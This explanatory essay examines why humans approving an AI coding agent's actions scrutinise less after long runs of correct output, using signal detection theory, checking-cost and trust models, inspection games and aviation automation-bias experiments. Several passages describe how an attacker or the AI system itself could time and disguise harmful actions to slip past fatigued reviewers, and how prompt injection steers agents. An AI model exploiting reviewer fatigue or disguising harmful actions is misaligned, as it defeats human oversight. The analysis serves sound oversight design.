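# How Correct Surrounding Output Lowers Human Scrutiny of an AI's Embedded Suggestions

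## What a reviewer of mostly correct AI work has to do, and how success is measured

Human review is a common safeguard for AI systems that are usually but not always right. A person looks at what the system has produced or proposes to do, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for such oversight where the risks are high. But when nearly everything a system produces is correct, the reviewer may check less and accept a bad item along with the good ones.

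Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands on the developer's own machine, to repair a failing test. Over an afternoon the agent requests permission to list folders, open files, run the tests and delete temporary files. The developer approves fifty of these requests, all harmless. The fifty-first looks like another clean-up, and the developer approves it too, but its path points one folder too high, so running it will erase a week of work that exists nowhere else.

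Each of those requests was an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action an AI agent proposes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues point out that the developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the assigned task. Deleting files, for example, can be right in one folder but ruinous in the folder above it. The developer can approve just that command or also approve all later commands of its kind, which then run without a prompt or a chance to refuse them. A refusal can apply to one command or to the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish the two. The developer often has little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line.

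Software has already taken over some of this checking. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced per-action prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, citing among other evidence a test with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

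### Four outcomes, and a misleading score

A command is harmless or harmful, and the reviewer (the person who accepts, corrects or rejects the system's output or proposed action) lets it run or stops it. For the afternoon above, the counts come out like this:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmless commands | 50 correct approvals | 0 false alarms |
| 1 harmful command | 1 miss | 0 catches |

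The harmful command is an embedded error, meaning a wrong or harmful item placed among correct items in the same output, session or queue.

Accuracy is a nearly worthless measure of a reviewer when almost all the work is correct. This developer's accuracy was 98%, with 50 of 51 decisions right. If 1% of a system's actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves 1,000 of them unread gets 990 right and scores 99%, despite missing all 10 harmful ones. A second reviewer who reads every request, stops 8 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly stops 20 of the 990 harmless ones gets 978 right and scores 97.8%, which is lower than the score of the reviewer who read nothing.

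A reviewer's success should be measured with two separate rates. The catch rate is the share of embedded errors that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while both rates are zero for the other reviewer. Both rates are needed because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything.

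Even a 2% false-alarm rate can feel high. The careful reviewer stopped the agent 28 times, and 20 of those stops were false alarms. This happened because prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are wrong or harmful, was low. When bad items are this scarce, a small error rate on the good ones is enough to produce more false alarms than catches.

In ordinary work, nobody can fill in the table's bottom row. A log can record that a developer approved a command, but if the harm is never discovered, no one counts the approval as a miss. Researchers and managers therefore test reviewers with planted errors, which are embedded errors they insert themselves so that they know how many there are to find.

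### Telling a weaker eye from a higher bar

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they cannot tell bad commands from good ones, or because they can but hesitate to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, distinguishes these two causes. Langer and colleagues apply it to people who oversee AI.

The theory places every item on a scale of how suspicious it looks. Good items cluster towards the low end and bad ones towards the high end, with some overlap. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong items from right ones, apart from any tendency to accept or reject, and it corresponds to the distance between the two clusters. The criterion is the cut-off point on the scale, or how much evidence of a fault a reviewer needs before rejecting an item. A reviewer can move it to suit the stakes, as *Sensitivity to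 visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. For example, someone who could lose a week's work to one bad command has reason to reject commands on slight evidence.

Both quantities follow from the two rates. Let *z* convert a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is then *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), and the criterion, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two terms. A positive *c* means a leaning towards approval. The figures below are worked examples, not measurements:

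| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Faults become harder to distinguish | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reviewer demands more evidence | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer looks at only half the items and approves the rest | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The second and third reviewers catch the same share of errors for different reasons, and only their false alarms reveal the difference. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this argument in *Beyond detection rate* about vigilance research, the study of how well people keep watch over time. They also warn that if the false alarm rate starts near zero, it can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. This is a problem for studies of approval prompts, where a reviewer may refuse almost nothing. An experiment that shows each person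 a single planted error can measure the group's catch rate, but it reveals very little about any one person's sensitivity.

The last row of the table can mislead in a different way. This reviewer reads only half the prompts, but judges those with the same ability and standards as before. The formulas still give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion because the other half is accepted unread. Someone who saw only those two numbers might redesign the display or urge the reviewer to be more cautious, even though the problem is the unread prompts.

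### Terms from the cockpit and the control room

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. The term entered this subject from aviation, where investigators applied it to crews who assumed all was well and did not check. Writers on AI agents describe something similar as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny, and that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard this as a core vulnerability.

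Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA concerned with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical diagnosis, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary signs from other sources. The developer who approved the fifty-first command made a commission error, since the agent proposed the deletion and the developer could have read the path. If the developer had instead skimmed an AI-written summary of the day's changes, seen no warning and looked no further, that would have been an omission error.

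Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, treats them as different manifestations of related phenomena in which attention plays a central role. The distinction is still useful because complacency concerns how often a person checks and automation bias concerns whose judgment the person follows, so a reviewer can open every file and still defer to the system.

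In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Calibration, a term they credit to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. Approval logs record behaviour, not attitudes, so a more practical definition of trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is.

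Good calibration will not protect the developer's files. If 98% of an agent's commands are sound, a developer who trusts it exactly that much is perfectly calibrated but still doesn't know which command is bad. Lee and See use a separate term, specificity, for trust that attaches to a particular part or function of a system. It would have helped if the developer had trusted the agent's test runs but distrusted its deletions.

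*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of this difficulty, predates the work on AI and is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator away. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible".

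That verdict applies only partly to approval prompts, because a prompt interrupts the developer and requires an answer, while a steady dial does not. Two other remarks in the paper fit much better. Bainbridge says that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. A standard remedy is to make the operator keep a written log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less attention than copying a number.

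Bainbridge also described a problem that more attention would not solve. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

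### Four reasons a catch rate can fall

At least four things about the situation could have led the developer to approve the fifty-first command, and people often speak of them as if they were one.

The most obvious explanation for missing the harmful command is the fifty good commands before it. To isolate the effect of a run of correct output, an experimenter would show some people the harmful command early and others the same command late, with the same total number of bad items for everyone. The experimenter would also have to control for time on task, because the late group is more tired when it sees the command.

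Low prevalence means that errors are rare across the whole stream of items, not just in the stretch before an error. When targets become rare, people catch a smaller share of them, which researchers call the prevalence effect. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of a clean run, because rare errors make clean runs likely. If 1% of commands are bad and errors fall at random, the chance that fifty in a row are good is about 60%; if 10% are bad, it is about 0.5%. An experimenter can separate the two by placing a clean run inside a session with many errors, or by telling people how rare errors are before they see any items.

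The label "AI" may also affect scrutiny. The developer knew that a machine had written the command, and might have read it differently if it had come from a new colleague. Researchers can test this by keeping the item identical and changing only the stated author. The label won't necessarily lower scrutiny, since a person who distrusts AI may look harder.

Finally, the error may have been hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking line that permits whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully won't reveal that code. Bainbridge described an industrial counterpart, in which automatic control compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until it is too late to save the process. A fresh, alert reviewer who sees such an item alone will often miss it too, so researchers need to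 compare against that reviewer before blaming the fifty good commands. Otherwise, a low catch rate after a long clean session might mean only that they chose a difficult error.

### Accidents, and actions that a system selects

The path that pointed one folder too high was an accident. Inside Anthropic, Claude, the model behind Claude Code, had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. That was also an accident, as far as Anthropic describes it. Accidental errors can be serious, but they aren't tailored to what the reviewer tends to miss, so some of them are obvious.

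A system can also select a harmful action. In a prompt injection, an attacker steers that choice by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Even without an attacker, an AI system might pursue an end its users do not want; the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control separately from reliability problems. A system can select harmful actions without planning to deceive anyone. If developers train it on reviewers' approvals, the training favours whatever reviewers approve, including faults they fail to see.

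Reviewers can catch a much smaller share of errors when an opponent chooses which errors to use. Suppose they catch 90% of plain errors and 20% of disguised ones, and four in five accidental errors are plain. They then catch 76% of accidental errors, but only 20% of errors from an opponent who uses only disguised ones, even with the same prompts and the same care. An opponent can also choose when to act, such as after fifty routine approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, including some that wear reviewers down with requests and others that give them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful act.

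## Theories of why correct output lowers scrutiny

The developer who approved the fifty-first command may have decided that reading it was not worth the time. They may have come to trust the agent after fifty good commands, or their mind may have been on another task. They may also have read the file path, thought it slightly odd, and approved the command anyway because harmful commands are so rare. All four explanations can apply to one person in a single afternoon, but they still need to be distinguished because a remedy for one may be useless against another. For example, a clearer display of file paths does not help a developer who has stopped looking at them.

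### Checking as a cost

Reading a command properly takes time and usually turns up nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a command is harmful, *h* the chance that a check finds the harm, *L* the loss if the command runs, and *c* the cost of the check (a cost in minutes here, not the criterion of signal detection theory). A check pays for itself when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of harmful commands, and a harmful command takes ten hours (600 minutes) to put right. Checking then breaks even when *p*, the share of commands that are harmful, is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 600), or about 0.2% (one in 480). Each check saves an average of 9.6 minutes of repair work if 2% of commands are harmful, but only about half a minute if 0.1% are. In the second case the check takes longer than it saves, so a developer who wants to minimize lost time should approve commands unread.

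Correct output affects the calculation through *p*. Each good command is slight evidence that harmful ones are rare, so the developer checks less. On this account, checking less does not reflect a failure of attention or judgment.

The break-even rate rises when harm is harder to detect or when someone else bears the loss. A line such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what it will do, so a check might find harm only 5% of the time, which raises the break-even rate to 3.3%. An employee who bears a tenth of the loss should, on purely selfish grounds, stop checking once fewer than about 2% of commands are harmful, which is ten times the employer's break-even rate.

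Checkers also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with the time spent looking. In Lijo's example, a fault takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing it causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes. The best policy is to skip checking when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, so reducing the error rate to a tenth shortens the best check by about 11.5 minutes per draft, as long as some checking is still worthwhile.

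The ideal worker sends out 0.85% of drafts with a fault in them however good the system becomes, until it is good enough for the worker to stop checking. Up to that point, improving the system only makes the work faster. The worker catches 92% of faults when 10% of drafts are faulty, 58% when 2% are, and 15% when 1% are. This prevalence effect, in which rarer faults are more likely to be missed, comes entirely from good time management. The 0.85% figure is exactly constant only under the exponential search law, and Lijo found that it drifts under other assumptions about how detection builds up.

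Fifty good commands are hardly enough, on their own, to justify not reading the next one. Lijo calculates that a worker needs 352 audited drafts without a fault to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The same arithmetic gives about 1,400 for the 0.2% threshold. Fifty clean commands rule out only error rates above 5.8%, nearly thirty times that threshold. The developer may have other grounds for confidence, such as months of earlier use, but the afternoon's fifty commands add little to those grounds, and they count only if the developer checked them.

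Workers who underestimate an AI's error rate lose time overall, but the loss doesn't show in the time they spend on each draft. Lijo compares two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One spends 34 minutes and fixes two wrong figures, while the other spends six minutes, fixes none and appears much more productive. In the model, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost to missed errors is counted, provided the true rate is high enough that both this worker and a well-informed one would check something. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

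Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes, as the model assumes. Lijo's own test used an AI reviewer with explicit costs in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. It also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas in the model checking shrinks gradually.

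### Trust learned from experience

Few people estimate *p* while working. Lee and See argue that trust instead guides how much people rely on a system that is too complicated to understand fully. That trust can rest on performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) or purpose (why someone built it).

A run of good commands is evidence of how well an agent has performed, but people also infer from it how the agent works, and that inference can mislead them. A developer who has watched an agent list folders and run tests without trouble may conclude that it works in a sensible way, and assume the same of deletions, which it has hardly attempted.

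Trust and checking also affect each other. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so that trust keeps growing even when the system occasionally fails. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are harmful and careful reading reveals four in five of them. A developer who reads every command finds harm in 1.6% of them. One who reads every tenth command finds harm in 0.16% of all commands, which is below the 0.2% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. The agent is the same in both cases, but the second developer arrives at a lower figure by counting every unread command as harmless.

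This loop works only while missed harm stays hidden. If the user discovers the erased folder the same evening, trust falls and then recovers. Lee and Moray tracked operators of a simulated plant and described their changes in trust with a first-order differential equation. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the remaining effect decays exponentially. The time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the operators' patterns of reliance. In a hypothetical case where the effect fades with a time constant of twenty commands, only 8% of it would remain after fifty correct ones, so the user would discount the fault faster than a statistician keeping a tally would.

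In the research Lee and See review, trust also held up better when reliability started high and then fell than when it started low and improved. People may therefore treat an agent that behaves well for the first hour more leniently afterwards than its full record deserves. The same research found that people gave disproportionate weight to a system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one.

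People can trust a system before it has a track record. Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of a system's purpose trusted it highly from the start. A developer who has read that an agent is built for careful software work may skim the first prompt as quickly as the fiftieth. In that case, the agent's earlier good commands did not cause the skimming.

A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently, which is some evidence that people can trust selectively. Selective trust may be harder to learn with a coding agent, because the controllers were separate devices, while the agent presents all its actions under one name and in the same kind of box.

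The theory's weak point is the step from trusting a system to checking it less, because self-confidence, workload and time pressure also affect how much people check. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency, then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. The result doesn't refute the theory, since the questionnaire measured a general disposition rather than trust in that particular machine, but it does mean that choosing sceptical reviewers may not help.

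### Attention taken up by other work

The developer was probably doing something else that afternoon, since much of the point of using an agent is to free people for other work. Divided attention is central to the account in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People naturally neglect a task that seems to need no supervision, and a run of correct output gives that impression.

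The clearest prediction is that a system's reliability should barely reduce how well people monitor it when monitoring is their only job. Lee and See cite a study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people with no other task detected almost all failures.

This account overlaps with the explanation based on the time checking takes. Other work makes each minute more valuable, and if a one-minute check effectively takes two minutes, the break-even error rate doubles to about 0.4%. The two accounts differ in how much control the person has. Someone saving time has chosen to skip the check and will resume it if the stakes rise. A distracted person may intend to check, look at the path and fail to take it in, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them. Higher stakes should restore only part of that person's performance.

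How the interface directs attention also matters. Lee and See describe work by Meyer that separates systems whose signal means "all is normal" from systems whose signal means "something is wrong". People were more cautious with the second kind. An approval prompt that appears before every action serves neither purpose well, because it appears whether or not the action is dangerous.

Learning and attention may be parts of one mechanism. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model built from networks of simple linked units. The model reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, along with the effects of task complexity, varying reliability and periodically returning control to the operator. However, quite different models could fit the same few findings.

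### A higher bar for rejecting

Signal detection theory explains why a reviewer who reads every command with full attention can still catch a smaller share of the harmful ones as they become rarer.

Suppose a command looks suspicious to some degree. That appearance is more typical of harmful commands than of harmless ones by some factor, the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds that this particular command is harmful. Approving it risks the cost of a miss, and rejecting it risks the cost of a false alarm. Rejection is the cheaper choice when the odds of harm, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the reviewer should reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds

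β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

β is the ideal criterion expressed as a ratio. If half of all commands are harmful and both mistakes cost the same, β is 1, and the reviewer should reject anything that looks more like a harmful command than a harmless one. If 1% are harmful, β is 99.

To turn β into a catch rate, assume that the good and bad items form bell curves of equal width on the scale of suspicion. The ideal catch rate is then Φ(*d′*/2 − ln β/*d′*) and the ideal false-alarm rate is Φ(−*d′*/2 − ln β/*d′*), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. With a sensitivity of 2, the results are:

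| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Ideal catch rate | Ideal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | Equal | 4 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times as high | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer's sensitivity is the same in every row. When 1% of commands are harmful, and blocking a safe command is as bad as approving a harmful one, the best a reviewer with this sensitivity can do is let nine in ten harmful commands through. Over 1,000 commands, this reviewer makes between nine and ten mistakes, only slightly fewer than the ten made by someone who approves everything without reading it.

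But it is strange to assume that missing a harmful command is no worse than refusing a harmless one when a harmful command can erase a week's work. If a missed harmful command wastes ten hours and a wrongly refused one wastes six minutes, the ratio is 100, and the ideal catch rate returns to about 84%. Out of 1,000 commands, the reviewer would then stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 157 harmless ones. Few developers would put up with that many interruptions for long, and the six-minute figure may not fully account for their annoyance.

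The rarity of errors therefore justifies a low catch rate only where misses do little harm. If developers with a great deal to lose still approve most harmful commands they have read, they may give more weight to the immediate delay from a refusal than to a loss that is only possible. Or they may set their criterion for refusing by how often errors occur, regardless of the stakes. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe's search experiments bear on this second explanation.

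Giving reviewers better information would help more than urging them to be careful. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and prevalence is 1%, raising sensitivity from 2 to 3 lifts the ideal catch rate from 10% to 49%. These figures depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where their assumed shape is least certain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

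For the same fall in catch rate, a stricter criterion for flagging commands reduces false alarms much more than leaving commands unread does. If the fall in catch rate from 84% to 32% came from a reviewer reading only 38% of commands and judging those as before, the false-alarm rate would be 6%, because skipping commands reduces catches and false alarms in the same proportion. If it came from a stricter criterion, the false-alarm rate would be 0.7%.

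### Whether complacency is a failing

"Complacency" may be an unfair word for checking less if that can be the best use of a reviewer's time. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word in 2000, writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*), when the fault may lie in the system's design. Moray later proposed that operators may monitor in a "eutactic" way, which Lee and See explain as balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure.

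Missing a failure does not prove that a person checked too little. Someone with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, and a failure can happen in any of those gaps. If the best policy is to read one prompt in three, a reviewer who follows it perfectly will still approve two in three harmful commands unread. Showing that a reviewer checked too little requires working out how much checking the situation called for and comparing it with how much the reviewer did.

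Accident reports seldom make that comparison. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, discusses a British rail investigation in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in track-worker incidents since 2005, present in 75% of them. The consultancy wonders whether investigators were using a convenient label. The 75% figure also explains little without data on how often the same factor was present when no incident occurred.

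One reply is to supply the missing benchmark and compare people's monitoring with it. Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People who worked with automation of constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the optimum, so they were not simply sampling sensibly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with blaming complacency for the poor monitoring.

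This does not fully support either side. In the model, the best sampling strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was. That is hard to reconcile with the checking-cost rule, under which a lower error rate always weakens the case for a check. How sensible a person's monitoring looks evidently depends on which costs the modeller includes.

A more basic reply is that people can sample sensibly given their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Aerossurance recounts a near miss close to Bessacarr, in Doncaster, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site that morning with trains still running. Because nothing had happened, they assumed that it would be just as safe after lunch, but one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about the danger of being hit by a train.

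Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose 2012 paper the same article discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. That question seems more useful for approval prompts too. A reviewer who doesn't know that a command can reach beyond its folder needs information, but one who knows and accepts the risk on an employer's behalf needs different incentives. Moray and Inagaki are right that a miss alone cannot show that a reviewer was complacent, but their argument doesn't establish whether reviewers estimate the risk accurately.

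### When something selects the harmful item

In all four explanations, the reviewer learns partly from past output how much to worry about the next item. This is reasonable for accidental errors if the work stays similar. It is unreliable when an attacker, or the system itself, chooses what the harmful item is and when it appears.

An agent influenced by an opponent who is waiting to attack would produce fifty harmless commands, and so would a sound agent. The commands therefore do not help distinguish the two, and the odds that an attack is coming are the same after them as before. The record may accurately describe the agent's accidents without providing evidence about attacks.

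Trust based on purpose fails in a related way. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. In a prompt injection, a stranger's text steers the agent, so the designers' good intentions are no longer a reason to trust what it does next.

The checking-cost rule also works poorly when harm is disguised. If disguise cuts the chance of finding the harm from 80% to 20%, the break-even error rate in the earlier example rises from about 0.2% to 0.8%. A reviewer who follows the rule mechanically would then check less, because each check is less likely to find the harm. This would help an opponent, so the sensible response is to find a better check.

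Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer checks an action and *h*, as before, the chance that a check finds the harm. The other side gains *g* from a harmful action that goes undetected and loses *P* if the reviewer catches it. Its expected gain is (1 − *qh*)*g* − *qhP*, which is zero or less when

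*q* × *h* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*)

If the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from success, the reviewer must catch at least 10% of bad actions to deter the other side. With checks that work 80% of the time, the reviewer can do this by checking one action in eight at random. With checks that work 20% of the time, the reviewer must check half of them. If the penalty only equals the gain, checks that work 20% of the time are not enough even when the reviewer checks every action.

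This condition does not include the past error rate. A clean record may exist because checking deters harm, in which case a reviewer who relaxes because of the record removes the deterrent. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the simple game reaches equilibrium when each side is indifferent between its options. The reviewer is indifferent when harmful actions occur at the break-even rate from the checking-cost rule, which is one in 480 in the example. At that rate, about 90% of fifty-command stretches would contain no harmful actions even with an active opponent.

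All of this assumes that the other side can be deterred. It must have something to lose, know roughly how often checks happen, and care about being caught. An anonymous attacker who plants instructions on a web page may lose almost nothing when a reviewer refuses the command, and can try again on thousands of other people. As *P* approaches zero, reviewers must catch nearly every harmful action to meet the condition. Accidents cannot be deterred, and whether an AI system would respond to the prospect of a penalty depends on the system and cannot be derived from the game. An opponent can also choose when to act, so a respectable average rate of checking offers little protection if there are long stretches without checks.

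### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A falling catch rate is consistent with all four explanations, so an experiment must also record other data to tell them apart. Each prediction below assumes that only one cause is operating.

| Observation | Checking as a cost | Learned trust | Attention on other work | Higher bar for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per item after a clean run | Falls | Falls | Falls if there is other work to do | Stays about the same |
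| Catches and false alarms | Shrink in the same proportion | Shrink in the same proportion | Shrink in the same proportion if items go unread | False alarms shrink much faster |
| Reviewers learn at the outset that errors are rare | Checking falls at once | Checking falls mainly with experience | Little change | Bar rises at once |
| Reviewers see one fault | Checking rises modestly and stays up | Checking rises sharply, then fades | Brief change at most | Bar drops modestly |
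| Other work disappears | Checking rises, because time is cheaper | Little change | Catch rate recovers | Little change |
| A miss becomes more costly to the reviewer | Checking rises | Little change while trust is intact | Partial recovery | More catches and more false alarms |
| Reviewers describe a harmful item they have just approved | They did not read it | They assumed it was fine | They looked at it but cannot recall it | They remember a doubt |

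## Simulator experiments on monitoring reliable automation

Aviation researchers ran the first experiments linking steady reliability to missed failures, using simplified flight tasks on desktop computers. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored other systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

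For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with changing reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The rarity of failures cannot explain this gap. The changing routine was about 72% reliable on average, between the two constant levels. If rarity alone set the catch rate, its users should have scored between the two constant groups, but they did better than both. Perhaps each ten-minute period of low reliability reminded them that the routine could fail. Failures were not rare in any group, since even the more reliable constant routine missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes.

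In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task. Participants then caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This fits the attention account. It also fits the account in which people weigh the time checking takes, since checking took no time away from other work.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, half of whom trained for 30 minutes and half for 60. Constant high reliability again increased complacency. This is a useful replication with a larger sample, but it is not fully independent because Indramani Singh worked on both studies.

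### The same events with and without an aid

Unlike the experiments above, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had automation with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

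Half the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Across the 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
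| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no directives) |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught 59% of the events that the aid did not flag, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. (The discussion in the NASA report gives 65%, but only 59% fits the report's totals.) Students also followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong directives, although checking the gauges would have shown that they were wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

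The students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where the aid was silent or wrong. But the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of those twelve is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. For a coding agent that can erase a week's work, the difference in harm would be far greater.

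This experiment tests the effect of having an aid, which is different from the effect of a run of correct output. Skitka spread the silent events over all eight flights and does not compare early ones with late ones. The two groups also differed in how often events came unannounced. Students without the aid had to keep watching the gauges because every event was unannounced, while only six in a hundred events were unannounced for students with the aid.

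The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, so learning the true figure would have given them even less reason to check. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it failed often tended to make fewer errors. Their distrust may have led them to check the gauges more, or checking the gauges may have shown them more of the aid's faults.

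Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no difference in how many unannounced events they missed (1.85 of six on average) or how many wrong directives they followed (3.25 of six). The co-pilot in each pair had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch displays, so a second reviewer with no other duties might do better. Neither telling participants that they must verify every directive nor printing "Verify" beside each one had a detectable effect.

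Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots because students in a laboratory may not care much about a simulated aircraft. The 25 pilots flew "glass-cockpit" airliners, which present flight data on computer screens. They missed about 55% of the automation failures that they had to notice for themselves. Nearly all of them also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning that their other instruments contradicted, and some later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

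The pilots' results weaken the objection that only novices behave this way. They do not show how much of the problem the automation caused, because no group of pilots flew the same events without it.

### One failure after a long correct run

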